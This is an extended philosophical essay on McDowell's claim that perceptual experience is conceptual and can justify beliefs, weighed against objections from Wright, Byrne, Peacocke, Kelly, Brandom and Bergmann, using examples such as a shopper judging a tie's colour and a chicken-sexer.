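5. So anyone who grants that experience has this purport cannot consistently hold that, even at its best, it gives people nothing better than mere appearances.

McDowell's 1982 paper already contains an early form of this view. He considers a man to whom it appears that it is raining, and notes that it is natural to say the rain itself can make it the case that the man knows it is raining. He suggests that this seems natural because what appears to the man is what he comes to know. He also suggests that we could not make sense of an appearance with that content if appearances always fell short of the weather itself.

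Wright objects, decisively in his view, that dreams and hallucinations also purport to be of objective reality, as when a man dreams that he is sitting by the fire in his dressing gown. If this purport were enough to make an experience fit to be direct awareness of the world, dreams would be fit for it too, and they are not. But McDowell argues that we understand misleading experiences by reference to those that reveal facts, somewhat as we understand counterfeit money by reference to real money. This doesn't require every experience with objective purport to be capable of revealing a fact, so it is compatible with any number of dreams.

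Another gap in the argument is harder to close. A defender of the highest common factor view can agree that we understand misleading experiences by contrast with successful ones, but give a thinner account of success, on which an experience succeeds when things are as it represents them and they caused it in a suitable way. A letter may describe a distant town, and its reader understands what it would be for the letter to be accurate, although no letter ever puts the town in front of her. The defender can ask why experience should be different. McDowell answers in his third step that a misleading experience passes for a case of seeing how things are, whereas a false letter passes only for a true letter. That is a fair description of what it is like to look at a tie, but his opponent can reply that it describes only how experience seems. Gersel later tried to support McDowell's conclusion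 with a different argument, from realism.

Much therefore depends on the first premise. McDowell thinks he can assume it in this dispute, because even Descartes doubts only whether things are as experience presents them, not whether experience presents them at all. If a more radical sceptic questioned the premise, he says, we would need a prior argument, perhaps Kant's own, to show that consciousness must include states that purport to be of objective reality. Wright suspects that establishing this premise is the important task. He imagines prisoners in Plato's cave who apply words for material things to flickering shadows. Their experience purports to be of objective reality only because they interpret it that way, whereas McDowell needs ours to do so in itself. To explain how it could, McDowell draws on Sellars, who holds that an experience has the content of a claim. On this view, the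 shopper's experience already draws on the capacities she would use in judging that the tie is green.

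## Mind and World: why experience must be conceptual

McDowell defends this view at length in *Mind and World* (1994), which grew out of lectures he gave at Oxford in 1991. Its main question is how thinking can be about the world at all, which comes before the question of how people know things about it. Unless the tie's colour can make the shopper's belief right or wrong, the belief is not about the tie, and nobody can ask whether it amounts to knowledge. McDowell calls this concern transcendental, borrowing Kant's word for inquiries into what makes thought about objects possible. In a 1999 lecture in Münster, published in Willaschek (2000), *Reason and Nature*, he suggests that people often mistake it for a concern about knowledge. They dimly sense that thought is losing its connection to reality, suppose that their beliefs lack proper justification, and look for a secure foundation.

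McDowell traces the concern to two thoughts that seem right separately but cannot both be true. The first is that thinking must answer to experience or, in W. V. Quine's phrase, face "the tribunal of experience". The second is that experience is a natural event, an effect of the world on the senses, and natural events cannot justify anything. Anyone who accepts both must conclude that nobody ever thinks about the world, which is not credible. Davidson avoids this conclusion by denying that thinking must answer to experience, while McDowell holds that some natural events can justify thoughts.

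### From answering to the world to conceptual experience

The argument of *Mind and World* can be set out in five steps:

1. Thinking is about the world only if it answers to how things are, and for beings who find out about the world through their senses, this means that it must answer to experience.
2. If experience affected beliefs only as a cause, it might excuse people for their beliefs but could not justify them, and their thinking would not answer to it.
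3. Only something with conceptual content can justify a belief.
4. So experience has conceptual content, which means that conceptual capacities are already at work in it.
5. People do not decide how things look to them, so these capacities are at work passively in experience, although people use them actively in judging.

McDowell objects that the Given "offers exculpations where we wanted justifications". He illustrates the difference with a banished person whom a tornado drops back in the forbidden place. Nobody can blame her for being there, but she still has no right to be there. Likewise, if the tie merely triggered the shopper's belief, nobody could blame her for holding it, but she would have no reason to think the tie green rather than blue.

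He bases the third step on the idea that someone who believes something for a reason can give that reason, at least roughly, if asked. She can give as a reason only something she can think. McDowell therefore amends Davidson's slogan that only a belief can be a reason for another belief. He says instead that a reason must be in the space of concepts, which allows experiences to be reasons too. Most of his critics attack this step.

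In the Münster lecture, McDowell distinguishes exercising a conceptual capacity from its being "actualized", or brought into play. Judging is an exercise, since a person who judges makes up her mind and is responsible for the result. Daydreaming is also an exercise, though an idle one. In experience, the world brings the same capacities into play and the person has no say in it. The last step therefore doesn't mean that people interpret a stream of raw sensations without noticing. Stefan Heßbrüggen-Walter, a contributor to the same volume, compares this to a film hero who learned martial arts to fight villains deliberately, and who has trained so thoroughly that the mere sight of a villain sets off his moves. These moves are still martial arts, but we can understand them only if we know what they are for when he chooses them. McDowell likewise thinks that we understand conceptual capacities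 through their use in judgement, and can then recognise them at work where nobody is judging.

Experience, so understood, is still not belief, as the Müller-Lyer illusion shows. In this figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has measured the lines does not believe that they are unequal, but the lines still look unequal to them.

The content of an experience also has a structure. The shopper might see a green tie on a brown counter or a brown tie on a green counter. Both experiences would involve the same concepts, but combined differently, just as the same words can form different sentences when their order changes. McDowell takes this idea from the British philosopher Peter Geach, who modelled judgements on spoken sentences, and extends it by modelling experiences on judgements. An experience has the content of the judgement that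 the person would make if she actively used the same conceptual capacities in the same combination. McDowell infers that it is no harder to see how an experience could justify a belief than how that judgement could.

This inference shows at most that an experience must have conceptual content to be a reason. Such content is not sufficient, because a sentence in a novel has it too, so McDowell has to add that an experience can also put the person in touch with how things are.

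McDowell first has to explain how a natural event could involve concepts. He accepts Sellars's contrast between the space of reasons and scientific description, but he denies that nature includes only what the natural sciences describe. Human beings acquire a second nature as they grow up, mainly by learning a language. Exercising it is as natural as digestion, although laws of nature do not capture what is distinctive about it. An impression on the senses can therefore be both a natural event and a reason.

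McDowell must also avoid the other form of the Myth, on which some knowledge depends on no other knowledge. Michael Williams accused him of foundationalism because he calls experience ultimate in the order of justification. McDowell replies that he gives experiences only the role that Sellars gave to observation reports. Experiences, like those reports, depend on the rest of a person's view of the world, because nobody can have one concept without having many.

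### Davidson's side of the seesaw

McDowell describes philosophers as caught on a seesaw between the Given and Davidson's coherentism. They appeal to the Given because they want something outside thought to constrain it, but find that the Given cannot justify anything. They then turn to coherentism, find that it leaves thought without any outside constraint, and are drawn back to the Given.

In the lecture, McDowell prefers his own way off the seesaw to Davidson's because he can explain why the view he rejects is tempting. He thinks people deny that experience can justify beliefs because they confuse nature with what the natural sciences describe. Davidson simply tells anyone who feels that thinking must answer to experience to stop feeling it. McDowell is right that this does little to relieve the feeling, but the idea that thinking must answer to experience could still be false even if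 Davidson doesn't explain its appeal.

*Mind and World* contains a more direct objection, based on a brain that a scientist keeps in a vat and feeds the signals it would receive in a living body. Davidson's claim that beliefs are by nature mostly true seems to apply to this brain too, because an interpreter would take its beliefs to be about the electronic states that cause them. This does not reassure McDowell, because if things could strike the brain exactly as they strike the shopper while its thoughts were about a computer, then how things strike her does not put her in touch with a tie.

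In *Spin Control*, Byrne (1996) accepts that this is a serious difficulty but offers Davidson two replies. Davidson could say that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, in which case the brain's experiences are nothing like the shopper's. Or he could deny that anyone could interpret the brain, and add that a thing with no thoughts has no experiences either. McDowell is badly placed to object to the second reply, since he has written that a brain's going through the right motions is no reason to think there is a mind in it.

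Byrne's two repairs answer the vat objection, but they ensure only that the shopper's beliefs are about ties. Neither makes the look of this tie her reason for thinking it green, and Byrne acknowledges that one may doubt whether Davidson ever explained how individual beliefs are justified. McDowell has a stronger case when he presses that doubt than when he claims that coherentism makes it a mystery how beliefs have content. Byrne finds little support for the latter claim.

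### Taking in a fact

In daylight, it looks to the shopper as if the tie is green. She would judge the same thing, and it is a fact. McDowell therefore says that a person who isn't misled takes in a fact. He contrasts this with an old picture of the mind as a wax tablet that objects dent. A theorist might work out from a dent what had made it, but the dent itself would not be a reason for anything. The shopper, however, takes in the fact that the tie is green, and she can use that fact in deciding what to believe.

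McDowell claims that a fact can be the content of an experience. To answer the worry that this is idealism, with a world made of thoughts, he separates the act of thinking from what someone thinks. When a person thinks truly that a tie is green, what she thinks is the case, and this is all he means by saying that a true thought and a fact are the same. His view therefore allows that the tie would have been green even if nobody had ever thought so.

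Echeverri (2009), in *McDowell’s Conceptualist Therapy for Skepticism*, argues that McDowell's account of content does not dispose of scepticism. *Mind and World* encourages readers to expect that it will, because McDowell writes there that worries about knowledge and worries about content express the same anxiety. Davidson offered a general presumption that people's beliefs are true, and since McDowell presents his view as an improvement on Davidson's, Echeverri asks him for a similar presumption about perceptual beliefs. But the identity of true thoughts with facts implies only that if someone's perceptual judgement is true, then what she judges is a fact. Descartes never denied that perceptual knowledge was conceivable, and a sceptic can accept this implication while suggesting that only one perceptual judgement in a hundred is true.

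Echeverri adds a dilemma about error. If experience always presents facts, then mistakes must arise between experience and judgement, so judging is not simply endorsing what experience presents, and a sceptic may wonder how often we make that step correctly. If experience sometimes presents what is not the case, then McDowell has to accept that the world contains facts that do not obtain. In Echeverri's example, Pierre mistakes his approaching father for a monster. It isn't a fact that a monster is approaching, but the thought that one is frightens him.

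McDowell has a reasonable answer to the dilemma. He can hold that true contents are facts without treating false contents as facts of an inferior kind. When experience misleads, what it seems to reveal is not a fact. If Pierre has a false thought about a monster, the world contains Pierre and his thought, and it is an ordinary fact that he is having it. The world does not also contain a non-fact about a monster.

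Echeverri's main point is correct, however: nothing about the content of experience shows how often experience is accurate. McDowell can reply that he never set out to show this, and in the Münster lecture he says that reassuring people about knowledge is not his main purpose. But then conceptualism, the view that all the content of a rational subject's perceptual experience is conceptual, does not answer the sceptic, and whatever answer McDowell has comes from the disjunctive conception.

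Echeverri also uses the distinction between excusing and justifying a belief against McDowell. He argues that if the shopper can't tell by reflection that her experience reveals a fact rather than merely seeming to, then by McDowell's own standard it only excuses her belief. A defender of nonconceptual content could also say that experience excuses her belief. McDowell must therefore hold that in the good case she can know that she sees the tie's colour, so this objection depends on the dispute with Wright, not on whether experience is conceptual.

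### Content without concepts

McDowell's main rivals here think that experience represents the world as being a certain way, and so can be accurate or inaccurate, without drawing on concepts. They do not think that bare sensations justify beliefs. Gareth Evans, McDowell's friend and Oxford colleague, held such a view in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), which McDowell edited after Evans's death. For Evans, a person's concepts come into play only when she judges on the basis of what her senses supply. *Mind and World* treats this view as another version of the Myth of the Given.

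Byrne asks why experience must be conceptual. He considers an experience that is accurate only if the thing in view is square. If someone could have that experience without having the concept of a square, that is, without being able to judge that things are square, then its content is nonconceptual. But that content may be the same as the content of the belief that the thing is square, so Davidson's complaint about sensations does not apply to such an experience.

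McDowell's answer relies on the requirement that people be able to give their reasons. Christopher Peacocke, who also defends nonconceptual content, had explained that when a person's perceptual systems are working properly and she has such an experience, there is a square thing in front of her. McDowell objects that this explanation gives a reason to Peacocke, who has the theory, but not to the ordinary person looking at the square.

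For the sake of argument, Byrne grants that people must be able to give their reasons. Someone asked why she thinks a thing is square can reply, "Because it looks square." She needs no theory to say this. She does need the concept of a square, which she already has if she judges that the thing is square. It doesn't follow that she needed the concept for the thing to look as it did. Inferring that her experience was conceptual because she reports it in concepts confuses the report with the experience. Byrne also asks what would be so bad about having no reasons of McDowell's kind for perceptual beliefs, only "schmeasons", Byrne's term for reliable causal connections.

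The argument about "because it looks square" is strong. McDowell can reply that if the concept comes in only with the report, the person's ground is really a belief about her experience, from which she infers something about the object, so her knowledge is no longer non-inferential. But Byrne can say instead that the experience itself is her ground and the report only identifies it. McDowell must then show that nothing can be a person's ground unless it already draws on her understanding before she judges, which is very close to what he set out to prove.

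Longworth (2023), in *Review of Reason in Nature*, distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that conceptual capacities do figure in perception. The stronger, which Longworth finds in Matthew Boyle's version of McDowell's view, is that the capacities a person uses to make judgments about things must also be at work when she perceives them. Byrne's argument counts against the stronger claim but leaves open that the experience of adults who speak a language is in fact entirely conceptual.

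One can also resist the third step while agreeing with McDowell about facts. Gersel and Jensen (2018), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on perception, point out that a milkman provides nutrition without being nutritious himself. Experience might similarly provide reasons without being one, by making the fact or the tie available to the perceiver. They take McDowell to hold that the experience itself is the reason. Yet in the Münster lecture he says that facts are available to perceivers as rational considerations, which seems closer to the view that experience only provides reasons. If so, the content of experience need not be conceptual just because the reasons it provides are. McDowell would answer that a fact is available as a reason only to someone whose understanding is already engaged. Critics will ask why her understanding cannot become engaged a moment later, when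 she judges.

Gersel once found the argument for conceptualism convincing, but now thinks that McDowell runs together two versions of the Myth of the Given (*McDowell's Overlooked Argument for Disjunctivism*, 2024). Gersel thinks McDowell shows only one of them to be a myth, and that people can avoid that one without holding that experience is conceptual. Gersel leaves the full case to another paper, but the steps above suggest where such a slip could occur. The tornado shows that it is a mistake to treat an impact with no content as a justification, but not that the same is true of a content without concepts, and McDowell uses the phrase "Myth of the Given" for both. Gersel keeps McDowell's other conclusion, that perception can provide reasons which guarantee the truth of a belief, and regards it as independent of conceptualism.

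McDowell's view also faces an objection from the opposite side. *Exorcising the Myth of the Given* (2022) distinguishes a nonconceptual Given from a non-doxastic one, which falls short of belief, and mainly argues against the second. McDowell holds that experiences are conceptual but are not beliefs, so a philosopher who rejects both kinds of Given will think he should have rejected the second too.

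### More shades than words

Evans denied that experience is conceptual because people can distinguish far more shades of colour than they have concepts for. The shopper may have the concepts of green, olive and emerald, but no word she knows picks out the exact shade she sees in the tie. The same is true of the shape of a face or the texture of a cloth.

McDowell replies that Evans forgot about demonstratives. While the shopper is looking at the tie, she can think of its colour as "that shade", using the tie as a sample. The resulting concept is exactly as fine-grained as her experience, because the shade she sees determines which shade the concept is of. McDowell also requires that she still be able to recognise the shade for at least a short time after the sample has gone, because a concept has to be usable in thought. This lets her think later, for instance, that the curtains at home are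 that shade.

Sean Kelly attacked this requirement in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience* (2001). Someone may reliably tell two very similar colour samples apart when they lie side by side, yet be unable to say which one she is looking at when she is later shown only one of them. Her experience distinguished the shades, but if having a concept of a shade requires being able to recognise it again, she had no concept of either, not even a demonstrative one.

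McDowell can reply that he requires only a short-lived capacity, and that someone who fails to recognise a sample after an hour could still have recognised it after a second. This helps less when the shades are so close that a person fails almost at once, as surely happens. McDowell could then drop the requirement that the capacity outlast the experience, but he would need some other reason for calling "that shade" a concept, since a capacity that works only while its object is in view looks more like attention than thought.

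Peacocke's objections concern how demonstrative concepts relate to experience. One, which Kelly discusses in *The Non-conceptual Content of Perceptual Experience* (2001), is that these concepts are too fine. "That shade", "that red" and "that scarlet" are different concepts, but a person who sees a scarlet scarf has one experience of its colour, and it is implausible that just one of the three concepts belongs to that experience. Kelly shares Peacocke's conclusion but finds this argument unconvincing. A scarf may look different to someone grouping it with red things than to someone grouping it with scarlet things, and a painter who knows dozens of reds may see it differently from someone who knows only one. If everybody does see the colour in the same way, "that shade" seems a good enough name for it.

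Peacocke (2001), in *Does Perception have a Nonconceptual Content?*, has better arguments. The concept expressed by "that shape" includes the general concept of shape, which a person surely doesn't need in order to see things as having particular shapes. A conceptualist might drop the general word and rely on a bare "that". Peacocke agrees that someone listening to a clarinet can think "that's beautiful", meaning its timbre, before she has learned the concept of timbre. But he argues that her thought is about the timbre, and not the pitch or the loudness, because of the way she hears the sound. The same interval on a piano, from middle C to the F sharp above it, can strike a listener as an augmented fourth or as a diminished fifth, even if she knows no musical theory and could not describe the difference. These ways of perceiving belong to the content of experience and make demonstrative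 thoughts possible. Peacocke concludes that experience cannot get its content from the concepts that it makes available.

This is the most serious objection from fineness of grain, because it doesn't depend on finding a shade that demonstratives miss. McDowell can resist it by denying that either seeing the shade or being able to think of it as "that shade" comes first. He takes them to be aspects of a single capacity, and holds that the tie itself, rather than some earlier layer of content, fixes which shade the concept is of. He can allow that the shopper needs to see the tie to have the concept. But if seeing it already involves the concept, he needs to explain what the concept contributes to the seeing, and a word she could utter only because she sees the shade doesn't seem to contribute much.

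Kelly thinks that demonstratives such as "that colour" are too coarse, not too fine. A white wall partly in shadow looks one colour all over, yet the shadowed part looks different from the lit part. "That colour" cannot express this difference, because it is not a difference in colour. Kelly also cites the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who said that the blue of a woollen carpet would not be the same blue if it were not a woolly blue. If a steel ball seems to match the carpet, one can still sensibly wonder whether it does. Kelly concludes that a person sees the colour of this object in this light, whereas concepts pick out features that do not vary with the situation.

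A conceptualist could add demonstratives for the object and the lighting. Kelly anticipates this and replies that indefinitely many features of the surroundings may matter, and that they change from case to case. But the shopper doesn't need to list them. She can think that the wall looks *thus* over there, and the demonstrative will cover whatever the surroundings contribute. Kelly's cases show that colour concepts, even demonstrative ones, don't capture everything in the experience of colour. They leave open whether some other demonstrative could, which again raises Peacocke's question of what such a demonstrative adds.

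### Animals and infants

A cat can watch a tie swing and a baby can reach for it, but neither can judge that the tie is green. If perceiving a tie takes conceptual capacities, and people acquire these along with language, McDowell seems committed to saying that cats and babies do not perceive. Peacocke holds instead that some of the content of human experience can be identical with the content of experience in creatures that have no concepts, or only much simpler ones. Whatever content a person's experience shares with a cat's would then have to be nonconceptual.

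McDowell's claim is about how perception gives reasons to beings who can reflect on their reasons, and he does not deny that animals perceive. He says that animals and people are both sensitive to features of their surroundings, but that people have this sensitivity in a special form. A cat responds to what it perceives as an opportunity or a threat, while a person can also use the same things as evidence in working out what to believe. McDowell denies that we can isolate a core of perception that is the same in both and to which people merely add concepts.

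McDowell made the same move about good and bad cases. It is legitimate, but it shows only that we cannot infer a common core from a likeness. There may still be a common core, and there is a good deal of evidence for one. The visual systems of cats and people work in similar ways, and both animals judge distances and avoid obstacles. McDowell can accept all this as a description of the mechanisms that make perception possible. But Peacocke's claim is about how things are presented to the perceiver, and McDowell offers an alternative to that claim without refuting it.

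A further problem is how infants learn concepts. Peacocke holds that experiences with nonconceptual content help to explain how people acquire concepts such as that of a diamond shape. This is plausible, since a child learning the word "green" must surely see green things first. On McDowell's view, newborns perceive as other animals do, and their experience changes in character as they learn to speak. So he has to accept that the perceiving from which a child learns her first concepts is not yet conceptual. This is consistent with his view, because the green things need not give her reasons to adopt the concept. Until she can have reasons, they prompt responses that adults correct. It is still hard to believe in a sharp boundary between the perceiving that trains a child and the perceiving that justifies her beliefs, since nobody could say on which day she crosses it.

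Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, tries to make the boundary gradual by proposing that the debate should be about capacities, not contents. A capacity is conceptual if its possessor can improve it by making use of how the features of a situation bear on one another. A chess player, for example, uses her knowledge of strategy to get better at seeing which pieces matter in a position. Perception in general can improve in this way, although people don't perceive things for a reason. They don't have to reflect while looking, because reflection comes in when they acquire and maintain the capacity. This answers the common complaint that McDowell makes perception too intellectual. It also implies that animals differ from people in degree, according to how well their capacities work together, and that language allows much more integration than would otherwise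 be possible.

Nagase's proposal makes conceptualism easier to accept but somewhat weakens the original argument for it. McDowell wanted concepts in experience so that experience could justify beliefs, and a capacity may be open to intelligent improvement without its exercises being reasons. A wine taster can train her palate through study, but this leaves open whether the taste or her belief about the taste supports her verdict. Still, McDowell's text gives good support to Nagase's emphasis on integration. In *Mind and World*, McDowell says that nobody could recognise the capacities at work in experience as conceptual if they did not belong to "a rationally organized network" of capacities for adjusting one's thinking. If so, the shopper's experience is conceptual partly because of what else she can think, including what she understands about ties, colours and lamps.

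## Whether observation needs background knowledge or experience: Brandom, Gupta and McDowell

If the shopper must already understand something about colours and lamps to tell the tie's colour by looking, her knowledge may be inferential. She may be using what she knows about lamps as a premise. Sellars's account raises this suspicion because he requires more of an observer than most philosophers do.

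Sellars sets two conditions on observational knowledge. The first is reliability. As McDowell explains it, if the shopper is inclined, in daylight, to say that a tie is green, one can safely infer that it is green. The second is that she must be aware of her own reliability. Someone merely trained to say "green" in front of green things would meet only the first condition. Sellars adds the second because a knower must be able to justify what she says, and she can't do that by citing an authority she doesn't know she has.

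The two conditions together seem to give the shopper an argument:

1. I am inclined to say that this tie is green.
2. I am reliable about colours in light like this.
3. So this tie is (probably) green.

If this argument is what entitles her to her belief, her knowledge is inferential. Her warrant is also defeasible, because even a reliable judge of colours is sometimes wrong, and in those cases both premises would be true and the conclusion false. McDowell himself had rejected this kind of account. He argued in *Mind and World* that a justified belief in one's own reliability could at best make perceptual warrant inferential, as Gersel, Thybo Jensen and Thaning (2017) point out in *McDowell's New Conceptualism and the Difference between Chickens, Colours and Cardinals*. So he has to explain how the shopper can need to know that she is reliable without inferring anything from that knowledge.

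### Two ways of resting on other knowledge

Sellars thought philosophers were wrong to assume that knowledge which presupposes other knowledge must be inferred from it. Someone who has seen a dozen faded ties in a sunny window may infer that sunlight fades dye, and her conclusion rests on her observations. But the observations also rest on other things she knows, in what Sellars called another "logical dimension". To see that the ties were faded, she had to know something about how cloth looks in different lights, but she did not infer from that knowledge that they were faded.

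In McDowell's example, someone asks the shopper what entitles her to call the tie green, and she may reply that this is a good light for telling colours. Her reply helps to justify her claim, but McDowell denies that she inferred the tie's colour from it. He seems right, because good light is no more evidence that the tie is green than that it is blue. To get an argument for green, she would have to add that she is inclined to say "green", and take that inclination as evidence of the colour, as a doctor takes a cough as evidence of illness. People occasionally do this, for instance when they trust their first guess in a quiz, but it isn't how they ordinarily tell the colour of a tie.

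McDowell says the same about the reply "I can tell a green thing when I see one." The shopper must have this competence, and be aware that she has it, to be able to learn a thing's colour by looking. When she meets these conditions and looks, her seeing that the tie is green warrants her belief that it is.

Sellars also thought that an observer needs inductive evidence of her own reliability. This requirement threatens to be circular, because she would have to collect the evidence by observing, but she cannot observe anything in the full sense until she has it. He replied that she may now remember earlier occasions when she correctly called things green, even though she did not then count as knowing their colour. McDowell thinks it is a mistake to require inductive evidence at all. He says this only in a footnote, and he still needs to explain what does entitle people to trust their eyes.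 Presumably he would say that a child who masters colour words learns to tell colours and, as part of the same achievement, learns that she can tell them.

McDowell agrees that looking gives knowledge only to people who know other things. He can say this without conceding Wright's main point, that experience supports beliefs about the world only for someone who already has a warrant for thinking that it generally reveals the world, because Wright's sceptic also needs the other knowledge to come first and from another source. McDowell accepts neither requirement. The shopper learned about lamps partly by looking at things under them. On McDowell's reading of Sellars, nobody can lay the foundations of empirical knowledge without having begun to build on them, which is why the image of foundations is misleading. A sceptic will call this circular. The circle would be vicious if the shopper had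 to establish what she knows about light before she could learn anything by looking, but she only has to know it when she looks.

### Bergmann's dilemma

In *Justification without Awareness* (2006), Michael Bergmann raises a more general difficulty for internalists. He asks what it takes to be aware of whatever justifies one's belief. The awareness is strong if the person takes what she is aware of to be relevant to whether her belief is true or justified, and weak if she does not.

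If the shopper needs strong awareness of her experience, she must at least be able to believe that the experience bears on whether the tie is green. That belief must also be justified, and she must be able to believe that whatever justifies it is relevant to it. The beliefs grow more complicated at every stage, and no human being could form them all, let alone justify them.

Suppose instead that weak awareness is enough. Then the shopper could be aware of her experience and still have no idea that it had anything to do with the tie's colour. From her own point of view, her belief would be no better than a hunch. Internalists usually complain that externalism permits this. BonJour imagined Norman, a reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power, who one day finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thought Norman was irrational to accept the belief.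 If weak awareness leaves the shopper no better off than Norman, it is hard to see why anyone should insist on awareness.

McDowell clearly wants strong awareness, since he says a knower must be aware of her entitlement. He can reply that the regress arises only if each new belief needs a new justifier. On his account, the shopper who sees that the tie is green can know that she sees this by using the same capacity, much as the visitor to the zoo could know that she was seeing a zebra. Nobody who understands the sentence "I see that it is green" needs a further reason to think its truth bears on the tie's colour. If someone asks how she knows that she sees it, she can mention the light and her eyesight again. The questions could continue indefinitely, but after the first one or two she would not need to know anything new to answer them.

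Bergmann could ask what justifies her in thinking that the light is relevant. McDowell could reply, following Sellars, that knowing this is part of having colour concepts at all. That is plausible, and everyone needs an answer like this. Lewis Carroll showed that if people could draw a conclusion only after adding the premise that their other premises support it, nobody could ever draw one. At some point a person has to appreciate that one thing supports another without relying on a further belief.

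This reply works only if the shopper can know that she sees the tie's colour, but Wright disputes that she can. If she can be aware only of what the good and bad cases share, she needs something else to connect what she is aware of with the tie, which starts Bergmann's regress.

Wright has since argued, for reasons of his own, that not every condition of a warrant can require evidence. Vuletić and Beck (2024), in *Empirical Reason and Sensory Experience*, describe Wright's example of a scientist running an experiment. She needs grounds for thinking that her equipment works, but she needn't first establish that her staff are not plotting to sabotage it. If she needed evidence for every condition on which the result depended, she would have to conduct a new inquiry into each, with conditions of its own, and could never finish. This supports McDowell's view that the demand for prior evidence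 must stop somewhere. But Wright thinks that a person may assume the exempt conditions without evidence, whereas McDowell thinks that the shopper knows that the light is good.

### Brandom's scorekeeper

Robert Brandom thinks that Sellars should have dropped the second condition. In *Knowledge and the Social Articulation of the Space of Reasons* (1995), he maintains that a person can be justified in a belief without being able to justify it. Someone who reliably recognises lighted candles in dark rooms may be entitled to say that there is a candle in front of her, even if she cannot cite her reliability as a reason.

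Brandom denies that a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things knows what colour they are. Similarly, a toddler of twenty months who says "The house is on fire" is not claiming that it is. His seven-year-old sister can make that claim, because she knows that if the house were on fire the family should leave, and that smoke in the kitchen would be evidence of a fire. Brandom therefore thinks that only someone who can reason has beliefs at all. But someone who can reason may still know particular things that she can give no reason for.

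Brandom still requires someone to vouch for the woman's reliability, and he gives this role to anyone who credits her with knowledge, whom he calls a scorekeeper. The scorekeeper takes her to be committed to the claim that there is a candle, takes her to be entitled to it, and endorses the claim himself. He may think her entitled to the claim without endorsing it, for example if he knows that she is looking into a mirror and that there is no candle behind it. Regarding her as reliable means being willing to infer, from her saying that there is a candle, that there probably is one. Brandom therefore keeps a modified form of Sellars's second condition, on which the scorekeeper must be able to cite her reliability even if she cannot.

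Brandom offers this as a friendly amendment and says that everything in McDowell's "Knowledge and the Internal" is true, but they agree less than this suggests. Brandom treats it as false that anyone can have a justification that rules out error, while McDowell thinks the shopper has one whenever she sees a tie's colour. On Brandom's account, someone facing a real candle and someone facing a reflection can be equally entitled to their beliefs, and the truth of the first belief enters the account only when the scorekeeper endorses it. This looks like the hybrid view with its two parts assigned to different people. Brandom accepts that knowledge is "in a certain sense" a hybrid status, but thinks this is harmless because both perspectives belong to the space of reasons.

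McDowell replies in his 2018 paper that Brandom misreads Sellars by assuming that whenever one thing supports another in the space of reasons, the second must be inferred from the first. On that assumption, the shopper could show that she is entitled to her claim only by arguing from her reliability. To keep her knowledge non-inferential, Brandom lets her offer the argument only after she has made the claim. That makes it easy to go on to say that she need never be able to offer it, provided that someone else can. McDowell removes the assumption by appealing to Sellars's other dimension of support. The shopper can cite the light and her own competence when she makes her claim, without using either as a premise.

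This is convincing as a reading of Sellars, and McDowell points out that Brandom himself says in passing, in his study guide to the lectures, that observation reports rest non-inferentially on other knowledge. The reading removes one motive for Brandom's account, but it does not show that a person needs to be aware of her own authority. There is a better reason to think so. Someone might reliably recognise candles but have no idea that she does. If a friend asked why she believed that there was a candle, she would have nothing to say, and if sensible she would probably withdraw the claim. The friend could still use her remark as he might use the reading on a gauge, but it would be odd to credit her with knowledge that she would give up after a moment's reflection. Externalists will reply that small children know a great deal and reflect on very little of it. Tyler Burge similarly complains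 that McDowell over-intellectualises perception. McDowell would answer, as he does about animals, that his demand applies only to those who can reflect on their reasons.

### The chicken-sexer

In *No Experience Necessary*, Brandom (2000) argues that an account of observation can do without experience. An observer must be able to respond reliably to things of some kind, as a pigeon or a photocell can, and to respond by making a claim, which requires knowing what follows from the claim and what would count for or against it. When she has both abilities and knows that she is reliable, Brandom sees no reason to put a further state between a green tie's effect on her eyes and her judgement that it is green.

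Brandom accepts that, on his view, almost anything can become observable. A physicist may begin by seeing hooked vapour trails in a cloud chamber and inferring that mu-mesons, a kind of subatomic particle, have passed through. With practice she may come to report the particles without first thinking about the trails, and he then counts her as observing mu-mesons. If somebody challenges her, she may argue from the shape of the trail, but this doesn't show that her original report was an inference.

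Brandom's most vivid example is the chicken-sexer, who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. Trainers correct her until she gets them right, and she learns that she is reliable, but she has no idea what she is responding to. Brandom had heard that chicken-sexers believe they do this by sight when in fact they do it by smell. Whether or not that is true, he thinks such a person has observational knowledge that a chick is male, and he expects McDowell to agree that she knows it.

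But McDowell, as Brandom reports his view, distinguishes the chicken-sexer's knowledge sharply from the shopper's. The chicken-sexer finds herself believing that a chick is male, though it doesn't look or smell male to her, and she has learned to trust such beliefs. So her warrant is in an important sense inferential, because it depends on her record, and an onlooker who knew that record could draw the same conclusion from her response. The shopper's experience presents the tie as green, so she doesn't need to consult her record.

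Brandom admits that this distinction is appealing but doubts that it explains anything. He asks how anyone could find out whether the physicist has an experience of mu-mesons or merely responds to them. If we can only ask her, he wonders whether a bad theory could have taught her to give the wrong answer. The word "looks" does not settle the matter, because on Sellars's account of it, which Brandom adopts, a chicken-sexer with a cold could say "seems male" simply to withhold her endorsement.

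McDowell's 2018 paper does not answer these questions. He concludes only that there is room for experience to do more than cause beliefs, and leaves its exact role for another occasion. His defence of Sellars also makes Brandom's challenge harder to meet. If the shopper's reliability can support her claim without being a premise, perhaps the chicken-sexer's reliability can support her claim in the same way. The chicken-sexer could say "I can tell a male chick when I come across one", just as the shopper says that she can tell a green thing when she sees one.

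Gersel and colleagues develop this difficulty. In *Mind and World*, McDowell required a person to be able to examine whether her experience is an adequate reason for her judgement. They take this to mean comparing the content of the experience with the content of the judgement, which she could do only if both were conceptual. But they find the outline of another model of justification, the Authority Model, in McDowell's reading of Sellars, and they think it fits his internalism equally well. They see no obvious reason why it should not completely replace the older model. If it did, McDowell would need a new argument that experience is conceptual.

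McDowell's best answer is that a condition has to enable something. The good light and the shopper's competence enable her to see the tie's colour, and the colour she sees is then her ground for belief. The chicken-sexer sees nothing comparable. Without her record, she would have only an urge to say "male", so the record has to support her belief by itself.

This difference also shows in what the two can do, which partly meets Brandom's demand. The shopper can hold the tie against a jacket, notice that it is a little yellower near the knot, and get a friend to look at the same patch. The chicken-sexer can't do these things with the sex of a chick, and may be wrong about which of her senses she is using. Brandom could describe the shopper's additional abilities as further reliable responses, but when someone has many such responses, and can direct her attention among them and check one against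 another, it seems perverse to deny that the tie looks some way to her. The physicist is harder to classify, because she can do all this with the trail but not with the particle. McDowell later redrew the boundary when he considered how a birdwatcher recognises a cardinal.

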